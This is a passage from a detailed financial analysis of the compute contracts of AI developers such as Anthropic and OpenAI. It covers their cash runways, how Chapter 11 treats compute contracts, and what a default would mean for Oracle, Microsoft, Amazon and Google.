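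### How long the cash would last

Anthropic received slightly less from its listing than the headlines suggested. The total in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes a private sale of $26 billion of shares to seven companies, among them Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. It also includes shares that the founders sold. Anthropic itself sold 956 million shares at $83 each, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), which comes to $79.3 billion. With the private sale, the company received about $105.3 billion before fees. About a quarter of that came from the seven companies, so the listing was partly a circular deal.

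After the listing, Anthropic had roughly $237 billion, including the $131.9 billion it held at the end of September. Its obligations for the following twelve months were $70.7 billion, or $5.9 billion a month. At that rate the money would cover 40 months, compared with 22 for the cash it held before the listing. But the bills will grow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If that includes the first year, the average after September 2027 is $9.8 billion a month, and the same cash lasts 29 months. Both calculations assume that every customer stops paying at once, and they leave out salaries, so they are useful for comparison but not as forecasts.

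OpenAI has not published what it owes over the next year, but its costs allow a similar test. Revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of $20.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $7 billion a month. At that rate, $100 billion would last 14 months without revenue. Anthropic's costs in the same quarter were $17.5 billion, and its cash would cover costs at that rate for about 41 months.

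The figure for OpenAI's cash is weakly sourced. It comes from *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), a machine-written article on the Chinese site Sina Finance that credits the news service Cailianshe. An error of $10 billion in either direction would change the result by about six weeks.

OpenAI's customers do pay, so a more realistic measure is cash burn, the amount by which a company's spending exceeds what it takes in. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had earlier forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 慢富生活. If it burns the rest evenly over the other three quarters, it will burn about $14 billion in the fourth, start 2027 with about $86 billion and end that year with $46 billion.

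OpenAI's plans call for more spending from 2028. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI projected a total outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 in a July presentation. If that total still holds, $193 billion of it falls between 2028 and 2030, or more than $5 billion a month. OpenAI's cash would then run out around September 2028, and it would need about $147 billion of new money to reach the end of 2030. The $20 billion it is now trying to raise would cover less than four months of that outflow.

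All of this assumes that OpenAI's revenue triples next year, from $35 billion to $105 billion, as the company has told investors it expects. If revenue only doubles, to $70 billion, and spending stays as planned, OpenAI's cash burn in 2027 would rise from $40 billion to $75 billion, leaving about $11 billion at the end of the year. This somewhat overstates the burn, because OpenAI would spend less if it served fewer users. Even so, its ability to pay depends more on next year's sales than on exactly how much cash it has.

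### Why OpenAI finds it harder to raise money

OpenAI has scaled back its funding round, which values it at $1.25 trillion, given investors more time to decide, and postponed its stock-market listing. According to Dina, two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly. Another investor, who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought the two companies' valuations were much too close together.

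OpenAI could borrow instead, and it has room to do so. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June the company had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on equipment and buildings. But no major agency has given it a credit rating, which makes loans expensive.

OpenAI's lack of debt is only partly reassuring. It spends little on buildings because its suppliers build and own the data centres, often with borrowed money. Stan points out that this arrangement allowed OpenAI's projected computing spending to rise between February and July while its projected cash burn fell from an earlier $305 billion to $278 billion. OpenAI's accounts therefore show little of what other companies have borrowed to serve it. Because OpenAI has no bondholders, its first missed payment might well be a computing bill.

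### What the totals for computing measure

The largest figures in the news are hard to compare because they measure different things. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, and the July presentation raised this to $856 billion. Part of that increase may come from a change in definition, since the February figure covered computing and the July figure also included infrastructure. The February and July figures are spending plans and don't show how much OpenAI has legally promised to pay.

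A third total, $750 billion, is for Anthropic's commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, calculated it from the October version of the filing by adding leased chips to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. The 2 November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion, and the 10 November amendment raised that to $900.9 billion. The totals cover signed contracts and leases, substantially all for computing and infrastructure.

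Anthropic's total is slightly higher than OpenAI's, but it is spread over nineteen years instead of five. Through 2030, Anthropic has signed for about half of what OpenAI plans to spend. It will probably sign for more. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already arranged for $125 billion to $150 billion of additional Google chips, which it left out of its table of obligations.

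Anthropic's commitments also differ in how binding they are. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276 billion, and it can escape them only in narrow circumstances, such as a serious breach by the provider. Its original agreement with SpaceX ran until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side could end it on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That contract is worth about $45 billion to SpaceX over three years, but if Anthropic gave notice, it would owe less than $4 billion more.

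### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic buys computing power years in advance, but about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many of its contracts let these customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June it had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, enough to cover less than two months of the obligations it faced from October.

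A fixed computing bill can turn a fall in revenue into a loss. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, a computing bill of 60 and other costs of 30, so it makes a profit of 10. If revenue falls by a fifth and other costs stay the same, the company still makes 2 if its computing bill falls in proportion, to 48, but loses 10 if the bill is fixed at 60. Computing's share of revenue in this example is close to Anthropic's, which spent 58 cents per dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sean.

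Growth has hidden this problem so far. Anthropic's computing obligations for the year from October are $70.7 billion, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. At that level of sales, it would have to draw on its savings just to pay for computing. By the end of October its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, which would cover the obligations but leave little for salaries and other expenses. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in the S-1.

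Some customers are already looking for alternatives. Meta, one of the largest, wants to rely more on its own models, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 59 per cent of executives at large companies planned to make more use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic has responded by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. These contracts pass some of Anthropic's risk to its customers, just as cloud providers pass some of theirs to Anthropic.

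Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer that orders too little computing loses customers to its rivals, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans for demand near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects demand to exceed about nine times in ten. This is cautious if the forecasts are sound. But Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, and nobody has much experience forecasting a business that changes so fast.

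Financial trouble at suppliers could also hurt AI developers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity. If they lose that financing, the capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

### The forms a failure could take

The mildest form is a fall in valuation. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and about $1.4 trillion two weeks later. The value of shareholders' stakes fell by a fifth, but suppliers lost nothing on their contracts. A low share price can still hurt suppliers if the developer spends more cash than it takes in, because such a developer pays some of its bills by selling shares. If OpenAI raised the $147 billion it may need at its present valuation, the new investors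 would own about a tenth of the company. At a valuation of $400 billion before the sale, they would own more than a quarter, and existing shareholders might refuse.

A developer that cannot raise enough money would probably ask its providers for easier terms. It could offer to take less capacity, take it later or pay part of the bill in shares. Providers have a motive to keep the developer running, especially if they own part of it, but each would prefer the others to make the concessions. Outside a court, nobody can force a provider that holds out to accept, and a provider under pressure from its own lenders may be unable to.

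A richer company could also buy the developer. If it buys the shares, the developer's contracts normally stay in force and the providers gain a customer with more money. If it buys only the technology and hires the staff, the contracts remain with a company that has little money left to pay what it owes under them. Few firms could afford either developer at its present valuation, and the most likely buyers are large technology companies, whose bids competition authorities would examine closely. A developer in trouble would be much cheaper, and the authorities might be more willing to approve a sale if the developer would otherwise close.

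Chapter 11 is the most serious of these outcomes, although the developer would usually keep operating under the same managers. Creditors must stop trying to collect old debts while the developer negotiates a plan to repay part of them, often with shares in the reorganised company.

### What Chapter 11 does to a compute contract

Under section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company (the debtor) can keep or reject an executory contract if the court approves. An executory contract is one under which both sides still have substantial obligations. A multi-year compute commitment would normally qualify, because the provider has yet to supply the capacity and the developer has yet to pay for it.

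To keep a contract, the developer must make up any missed payments and show that it can pay future bills. It must keep or reject each contract as a whole, but it could keep a cheap one with Amazon, say, and reject an expensive one with another company. It can usually also transfer a contract to a buyer, even if the contract forbids this.

The developer can often wait until the court approves its repayment plan before deciding whether to keep the contract. That may take many months, although the provider can ask the judge to set an earlier deadline. Until then, the provider usually cannot cancel merely because its customer is bankrupt, or cut off service over old unpaid bills. It has a right to payment for whatever the developer uses after the bankruptcy filing, and that claim ranks ahead of ordinary debts. But the provider cannot safely promise capacity that the developer has reserved and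 is not using to a new customer while the developer might still keep the contract.

Rejection counts as a breach of contract that occurred just before the bankruptcy, and the provider can then file an unsecured claim for damages. The damages are roughly the payments the provider has lost, minus the costs it saves and what it earns, or reasonably could earn, by renting the capacity to others.

Suppose a developer rejects a provider's contract, which has four years left at 60 a year. A second provider has an identical contract, and other creditors have claims of 240. The developer has 100 to share among all its unsecured creditors. For simplicity, the example assumes that the providers save no costs.

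| | New tenants pay 40 a year | New tenants pay 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the provider expected | 240 | 240 |
| Revenue from new tenants | 160 | 40 |
| Claim for damages | 80 | 200 |
| All unsecured claims | 80 + 80 + 240 = 400 | 200 + 200 + 240 = 640 |
| Payment per dollar of claims | 25 cents | 16 cents |
| Payment to the provider | 20 | 31 |
| Provider's loss | 60 | 169 |

When rents fall, the provider earns less from new tenants and has a larger claim against the developer to make up for it. But every other provider's claim grows at the same time, and the developer has no more money to share among them, so the payout per dollar claimed falls when the providers need it most. This payout is the recovery rate in the contagion models, and the example shows why it is a mistake to choose one number for it in advance.

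Cloud providers would recover even less if the developer had borrowed against its assets before it failed, because those lenders would be repaid first. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to borrow in the debt markets, so new lenders could gain priority over the cloud providers in the next two years, even if the providers' own contracts don't change.

When a tenant rejects a lease of property, the Bankruptcy Code also caps the landlord's damages for future rent at between one and three years' worth, depending on how long the lease had left to run. For example, if a tenant rejected a lease with twenty years left at $10 million a year, the landlord could claim $30 million for future rent, not $200 million. The cap matters for Anthropic, which has signed a twenty-year lease on a data-centre campus in Kentucky. It would probably not apply to a cloud contract, which is usually a service and not a lease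 of property. With billions of dollars at stake, creditors would have a strong incentive to dispute whether a contract is a service or a lease.

A small case from 2022 shows how a customer's bankruptcy can weaken its computing supplier. The cryptocurrency lender Celsius paid Core Scientific to house and power its bitcoin-mining machines. Celsius entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in July, and the two companies disputed who should pay for soaring electricity costs. Core Scientific entered Chapter 11 that December, blaming Celsius's unpaid charges, expensive power and the low price of bitcoin. It then used its own bankruptcy to reject the contract with Celsius. The bitcoin price had hurt both companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage to Core Scientific came from Celsius.

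### Could either fail by the end of 2028?

The argument that OpenAI could fail starts with its own projections, which imply that it will need new money before the end of 2028. It has missed its 2026 forecast for cash burn by a wide margin, and it needs revenue to triple in 2027 while it cuts prices to compete. Investors are hesitating to provide $20 billion, and OpenAI may need several times as much. If sales disappointed, it would probably burn more cash just as its shares became harder to sell. Market conditions have also worsened. The Nasdaq index fell more than 11 per cent between early October and Anthropic's listing.

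OpenAI has time and a fast-growing business, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it will fail. Its revenue rose almost 50 per cent in a single quarter, and sales to businesses doubled. Even after a year of heavy spending in 2027, it would have tens of billions of dollars left if its forecasts held. It could also slow its expansion, since much of the $856 billion is a plan it may still be able to change. Its providers would lose a great deal by pushing it into court, and with no debt in June and sales of this size, it could probably find lenders if it paid enough interest.

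OpenAI looks much more likely to accept a lower valuation and renegotiate its contracts than to enter Chapter 11 bankruptcy. To go bankrupt before 2029, it would probably have to miss its revenue forecast badly, fail to persuade investors to cover the shortfall, and fail to agree new terms with its suppliers.

Anthropic is much safer over the same period. Institutional investors placed orders for about $400 billion of its shares, roughly five times the amount on sale, and the money it raised would alone pay for well over a year of computing. Anthropic would run out of cash by the end of 2028 only if its revenue collapsed, rather than just growing more slowly than it hoped. The greater risk comes later, because its bills rise towards 2030 and it has no comparable guarantee of income. A fall in demand large enough to bring down Anthropic would almost certainly hit OpenAI first.

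## Oracle: a cloud provider that borrowed to serve one customer

Oracle would probably suffer more than any other large cloud provider if OpenAI could not pay. It still sells the databases and business software that made its name, but by September 2025 it had also agreed to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than three times what Oracle's entire cloud infrastructure business earned in the year to May 2026. It is also well above the $35 billion of revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026.

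OpenAI's annual bill will probably start below the $60 billion average and rise, because OpenAI can only rent finished buildings. CBINEWS's *甲骨文自曝AI豪赌风险* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites an estimate of up to $30 billion a year, starting in 2027. If the early bills are that small, later ones will have to exceed $60 billion for the total to reach $300 billion.

### What Oracle owes in order to deliver

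Oracle rents most of its new data centres from other companies, fills them with servers and sells the computing to its customers. It therefore owes rent to the buildings' owners, payments to its suppliers, and interest and principal to its lenders. Most of the figures below come from Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed in June. The more recent figure for leases that have not begun comes from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

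| Obligation | Amount | When Oracle must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, 31 May 2026 | $129.5 billion | About $40 billion by May 2031, the rest by 2066 |
| Leases already running, 31 May 2026 | $53.3 billion | About $4.4 billion in the year to May 2027 |
| Leases not yet begun, 31 August 2026 | $288 billion | Over 15 to 19 years, mostly starting by mid-2029 |
| Cloud infrastructure equipment, signed after 31 May 2026 | $19 billion | Over five years |
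| Electricity and other purchases, 31 May 2026 | $13.3 billion | More than half after May 2031 |

The leases that have not begun are the largest item, and they do not yet appear on Oracle's balance sheet. They rose from about $100 billion in August 2025 to $248 billion three months later. Bryant (2025) pointed out in *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'* that Oracle disclosed the new figure only in a detailed filing the day after it announced its results.

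A dollar due in 2040 is worth less than a dollar due now, so Oracle's future rent has to be discounted before it can be compared with its debt. If Oracle pays the $288 billion in equal instalments over 17 years, the middle of the range, it will pay $16.9 billion a year. Discounted at 5.7 per cent, the interest rate Oracle uses to value its existing leases, those payments are worth roughly $180 billion on the day the leases begin, which is more than Oracle owes all its lenders.

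The leases also last much longer than the contract they support. If a lease runs for 17 years and OpenAI's contract for five, Oracle owes another 12 years of rent after the contract ends. On the same assumption of equal instalments, that rent is about $203 billion, or 71 per cent of the total. Oracle therefore needs OpenAI to renew, or other customers to take its place, even if OpenAI pays every bill on time.

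Chips are the other large expense. Oracle's capital spending, which goes mainly on equipping data centres, rose from $21.2 billion in the year to May 2025 to $55.7 billion a year later. It spent another $28.5 billion in the three months to August 2026. In that quarter its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $5.4 billion, and the gap would have been $16.8 billion without the $11.4 billion that customers paid in advance. Such prepayments protect Oracle if a customer fails, but Oracle still has to supply the computing that customers have paid for.

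### OpenAI's share of the backlog

Oracle (2026) reported a contract backlog of $664 billion at the end of August, but it has never said how much of this comes from OpenAI. The best available estimate comes from bondholders suing the company, who allege that OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion, or roughly two-thirds, of the $455.3 billion backlog in August 2025 (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*). According to CBINEWS, Safra Catz, Oracle's former chief executive, put the backlog from all other customers at about $155 billion, which fits this estimate.

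If OpenAI still accounts for $300 billion of the backlog, its share is now 45 per cent. Its share has probably fallen, because other customers have since signed large contracts. When the backlog grew by $68 billion in the autumn of 2025, Oracle attributed the growth to new commitments from Meta, Nvidia and others. But OpenAI may also have signed for more capacity, which would put its share above 45 per cent.

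Oracle's newer contracts are safer for it than its older ones. In June 2026 Oracle (2026) said that in most of its recent large AI contracts, customers had either paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own. The prepayments and supplied chips came to $75 billion. If a customer breaks such a contract, Oracle still has to pay for the building but does not face a large bill for chips. Oracle has not said that the original OpenAI contract works this way, and its heavy borrowing suggests that most of that contract does not.

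### How markets and creditors reacted in 2026

Oracle's borrowing costs rose between its $18 billion bond sale in September 2025 and its $25 billion sale in February 2026. The interest rate on new thirty-year bonds rose from 5.95 to 6.70 per cent, and the rate on new ten-year bonds rose by half a percentage point. Changes in general interest rates may explain part of the increase, but lenders had also learned between the two sales how much rent Oracle had promised to pay.

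Oracle warned in its annual report, filed on 22 June, that if important customers could not pay, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" without the revenue to cover them. It said that its leases typically do not match its customers' contracts in length or price, and that it might be unable to find new tenants on acceptable terms. It also said that some customers might carry heavy debts of their own, and that credit checks could not eliminate the risk that they would not pay.

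Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning does not mean that Oracle expected OpenAI to default. Still, *甲骨文的AI焦虑*, a Chinese-language article by 卜, describes the level of detail as unusual for a large technology company. It also cites Bloomberg's view that the unnamed customer was OpenAI. Oracle's shares fell 35 per cent in June. The warnings cannot explain the whole fall, since they came late in the month, and news that OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing also hurt the shares. The decline continued after June, and by 2 December the shares stood at $107, less than half their price at the end of May.

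The credit rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's rating in July to BBB−, the last step above junk. Both S&P and its rival Moody's already had Oracle on a negative outlook, a warning of a possible downgrade, when CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* examined the company's new leases. Most of the largest cloud providers have much higher ratings.

The price of credit default swaps on Oracle's debt rose as well. A rough formula converts such a price into a yearly chance of default:

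yearly chance of default ≈ swap price ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

For example, if a swap costs 2 per cent a year and lenders expect to recover 40 per cent of their money, the price implies a chance of default of about 3.3 per cent a year. This probably overstates what traders believe, because sellers of insurance also want a reward for taking the risk. Some of the rise in the price of Oracle's swaps may also reflect fear about AI in general rather than about Oracle's own finances. OpenAI had no bonds to insure, so a lender worried about OpenAI could buy protection on Oracle instead.

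Construction ran into trouble at Project Jupiter, a data-centre campus in New Mexico that is one of the sites planned for Oracle's work with OpenAI. The project was the subject of a force majeure notice, in which one party to a contract claims that events beyond its control prevent it from meeting its obligations. The loan financing the project was also priced below its face value, which means that investors wanted a higher return for the risk. A buyer who pays 95 cents for each dollar of a five-year loan earns roughly one percentage point a year more than the stated interest.

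In both events, the danger spreads from the building site to Oracle and then to OpenAI, rather than from OpenAI to Oracle. Neither means that OpenAI had missed a payment. Late buildings would delay the revenue Oracle expects from OpenAI, and Oracle warns in its annual report that delays can leave it paying for capacity that earns nothing, or owing penalties. A discount on one loan can also make the next site harder to finance. Banks that arrange such loans usually plan to sell much of them to other investors, and if they can sell only at a loss, they are less able and less willing to lend again.

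On 2 December a New York judge, Andrew Borrok, refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Oracle by investors who had bought the $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. Oracle told those buyers that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". The bondholders say this was misleading because Oracle already planned to borrow more. They bought the bonds about two weeks after Oracle signed the OpenAI contract. About seven weeks later, according to their complaint, Oracle obtained $38 billion of loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin. They also say that Oracle hid how heavily it depended on OpenAI.

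The ruling does not decide whether any of this is true. But the bondholders are suing under a law that generally requires them to show only that the offering documents contained an important false statement or omission, not that Oracle meant to deceive anyone. Ehsan notes that the case could also force Oracle to hand over details of the OpenAI contract, which would help outsiders judge the risk. They do not currently know the minimum commitment, the payment schedule or OpenAI's rights to cancel.

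Oracle's obligations are also hard to count. Its own list of borrowings contains no new loans on the scale of the $38 billion, which suggests that the owners of the data centres borrowed the money and that Oracle will repay it indirectly, through rent. If so, adding the $38 billion to the $288 billion of future leases would count some of the same obligations twice.

### What "fully funded" covers

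Oracle replied to doubts about its finances on 20 November, before the court ruling. It had just raised $20 billion by selling debt and shares, and it said it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract. In a statement reproduced in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026), it added that any reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Its shares rose by as much as 3.3 per cent in after-hours trading.

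"Fully funded" refers to the cost of building and equipping the data centres, not to OpenAI's ability to pay to use them. The funding includes vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to Oracle or let it pay later, so Oracle will have to repay some of the money. Oracle did not disclose the total or how much came from suppliers.

The claim is nevertheless plausible. In June, Oracle said it would raise about $40 billion in the year to May 2027. It matched that plan by raising $20 billion from share sales over the summer and another $20 billion in November, although it had not expected to issue any more debt during 2026. Construction has also advanced. The campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained a recent model, is nearly complete, and Oracle expected to receive the first racks of new Nvidia chips at its next large Texas site within weeks.

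Oracle's forecasts depend much more on OpenAI. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive between December 2027 and May 2028, and aims for more than $30 billion in the following year to pay for further growth. By OpenAI's own projections, OpenAI would run out of cash around September 2028, early in Oracle's target year, unless it raised more.

If OpenAI failed, Oracle would try to rent the capacity to someone else. Its managers say they can reassign computing between customers within hours, according to Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. That may be technically true, but Oracle would also need to find customers for tens of billions of dollars of computing a year, at prices that cover its costs.

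### A stress test: OpenAI pays half its bill

Oracle's filings, with some assumptions, provide an estimate of how high that price must be. If OpenAI owes the average of $60 billion in one year, but pays $30 billion and gives up half of its capacity, Oracle loses $30 billion of revenue, a third of the $90 billion it forecasts for the year to May 2027.

Assume also that all the leases that have not begun will serve OpenAI, with rent spread equally over 17 years, and that the leases already running serve other customers. Interest stays at $5.6 billion a year, four times the $1.4 billion that Oracle paid in the quarter to August 2026. The idle half of the capacity has to cover half of the new rent and half of Oracle's total interest.

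| Payments that remain, per year | Whole company | Idle half of OpenAI's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rent on leases not yet begun | $16.9 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Rent on leases already running | $4.3 billion | None |
| Interest | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Total | $26.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Total as a share of the lost $30 billion | 89 per cent | 38 per cent |

Oracle would have to charge new tenants at least 38 per cent of OpenAI's price to cover the idle capacity's share of rent and interest. The figure is 41 per cent if the leases run for 15 years and 35 per cent if they run for 19. The 89 per cent in the middle column is the price Oracle would need if revenue from the idle half had to cover the whole company's payments to landlords and lenders. That test is too harsh, because OpenAI and Oracle's other customers would still be paying their own bills.

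Even the 38 per cent figure is pessimistic, because it counts all the new leases and all of Oracle's debt. Some of the leases must be for Oracle's other large AI customers, and much of the debt is older than the OpenAI contract. But the figure leaves out electricity, which new tenants would also have to cover, and the cost of the chips.

Including the cost of chips raises the required price considerably. Oracle's capital spending was about $84 billion in the fifteen months to August 2026. If all of it bought equipment for OpenAI that will last five years, the idle half would have to earn back another $8.4 billion a year, and the required price would rise to 66 per cent of OpenAI's. At prices between 38 and 66 per cent, Oracle could pay its landlords and its interest but would not recover the cost of the equipment. It would then struggle to repay its debts as they fell due, unless the money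 came from its other businesses.

If OpenAI paid nothing and gave up all its capacity, the percentages would be the same, but Oracle would have to find tenants for twice as much capacity.

Oracle could probably survive even if it found no new tenants, thanks to its older business. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion of cash in the year to May 2026, after interest and rent on the leases then running. About $4.6 billion of that came from prepayments, which leaves $27.4 billion. In a year with no money from OpenAI or new tenants, Oracle would have to pay $16.9 billion in new rent, about $1 billion in extra interest and $3.8 billion for equipment it has already agreed to buy. That would leave $5.7 billion, about as much as it now pays in dividends. But it also has to repay $10.1 billion of debt in the year to May 2028, so it would need to use its savings, cut the dividend or borrow.

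This is slightly optimistic, because some of the cash in 2026 already came from OpenAI, and Oracle would have to stop almost all other investment in data centres. But Oracle had $31.9 billion of cash and short-term investments in May, enough to cover such a shortfall for several years. If it lost OpenAI, Oracle would therefore be much more likely to lose its investment-grade rating than to go bankrupt.

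### What a fall to junk would change

One more downgrade by S&P would take Oracle to BB+, the highest junk rating. The interest on almost all of its existing bonds is fixed, so it would not change. Oracle would pay slightly more on its bank credit line, where the margin ranges from 0.875 to 1.5 percentage points depending on its rating. Even if it borrowed the full $10 billion, going from the lowest margin to the highest would add only $62.5 million a year in interest.

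A junk rating would hurt Oracle when it needs to borrow again. Oracle has to repay about $40 billion by May 2031. If it replaced all of that with loans that cost two percentage points more, an assumed figure, its interest bill would eventually rise by about $800 million a year, which it can afford. A bigger problem is that it might not be able to borrow very large sums at all. The market for junk bonds is much smaller than the market for investment-grade ones, and Oracle would enter it with more debt than almost any other borrower.

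Some of Oracle's current bondholders would also have to sell, either because their rules bar them from holding junk bonds or because they track an index that excludes such bonds. Index compilers usually consider several agencies' ratings, so a downgrade by S&P alone might not remove Oracle from an index. If a second agency also cut Oracle to junk, the forced sales could lower the price of its bonds and cause losses for investors who had never lent to an AI developer.

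A downgrade would affect more than Oracle's bonds. Oracle warns in its annual report that a downgrade could also restrict its access to short-term loans, worsen the terms of its data-centre leases, disqualify it from contracts with some customers and require it to post more collateral. In a crisis, the collateral requirement is the most dangerous of these, because Oracle would have to provide cash or bank guarantees at once, while its interest costs would rise only as it replaced maturing loans.

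Oracle's bank agreement separately requires its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation to be at least three times its net interest expense. If they fall below that, the banks can cancel the credit line and demand repayment of anything drawn from it. Oracle comfortably met this requirement in the quarter to August 2026, when its operating income alone was almost five times its interest. It had borrowed nothing on the line at the end of May, so a breach would mainly remove a $10 billion reserve.

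A junk rating therefore matters more if Oracle still needs to borrow. If OpenAI pays in full and the November forecasts hold, Oracle can finance its own growth from mid-2028 and could manage with a poor rating. If OpenAI pays only half, the lost $30 billion would eliminate most or all of the free cash flow Oracle is aiming for that year, and Oracle would have to issue bonds again when lenders had the most reason to refuse.

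## Microsoft, Amazon and Google: large cloud providers that also own shares in the developers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn far more from their older businesses than Oracle does, so an unpaid bill from a developer would cost them a smaller share of their cash. But each also owns a large stake in a developer.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
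| Stake | About 27 per cent (March 2026) | About 14 to 17 per cent (estimate, June) | About 14 per cent (June) |
| Book value of the stake | At most about $15 billion (estimate, March) | About $133 billion (estimate, June) | About $135 billion (estimate, June) |
| Revenue from the developer | $10 billion in the September quarter | $11.0 billion a year (average contract minimum) | $16.5 billion a year (average contract minimum) |
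| Developer's part of the backlog | Roughly 40 per cent of $677 billion (estimate) | At least 19 per cent of $578 billion | At least $121.3 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $58 billion in the September quarter | $168.3 billion in the year to September | $41 billion to $51 billion in the September quarter (estimate) |

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it pays for new buildings and equipment. Amazon's figure comes from its third-quarter results (Amazon (2026)), and Microsoft's from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. The range for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is an estimate. Alphabet spent about $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter and its free cash flow turned negative, according to marktEINBLICKE's *Alphabet* (2026), so its operations must have brought in less than that, which sets the upper end. The lower end is its operating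 income of $40.6 billion, from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

### Microsoft's income from OpenAI

OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the three months to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, or from search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). It also equalled almost half of OpenAI's costs for the quarter.

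This income is growing quickly. It was $24.1 billion in the full year to June, including revenue-sharing payments as well as charges for computing (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of payments at that year's average rate. Microsoft had already counted this money as revenue.

Estimates of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog changed during the year because of one very large contract. The backlog was about $391 billion in September 2025. In October, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and by the end of December the backlog was $625 billion. Managers told investors in January that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of it, or about $281 billion, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese transcript of the earnings call.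 The rest of the backlog had grown by 28 per cent in a year, which implies that OpenAI's share was only about a tenth a year earlier.

The 45 per cent figure is now out of date. Other customers signed contracts, bringing the backlog to $677 billion in September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, while OpenAI's part shrank as Microsoft delivered the computing. If OpenAI signed nothing new, subtracting $10 billion for the September quarter from its $281 billion leaves 40 per cent of the backlog. Using the original $250 billion instead gives 37 per cent. Microsoft has not necessarily become less dependent on OpenAI, because OpenAI's payments are growing much faster than Microsoft's other revenue.

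### What Anthropic has promised each provider

Sean lists Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three providers from the 2 November amendment to the company's prospectus. Together they make up a little under a third of all the commitments Anthropic has signed.

| Provider | Minimum commitment | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
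| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it, or fails to deliver capacity |

The Google and Amazon contracts include a clause that makes Anthropic pay any shortfall. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion for capacity it had not used. The clause protects Google if Anthropic wants less computing and can still pay, but much less if Anthropic is bankrupt, because the shortfall would then be an unsecured claim.

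Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, so a construction delay could cause Microsoft to lose revenue rather than just receive it later. If a tenth of the capacity arrived late and Anthropic cancelled it, Microsoft's backlog would shrink by about $4.5 billion. Microsoft rents some of its chips from other companies, and in late October it told investors that some of that rented capacity was running late.

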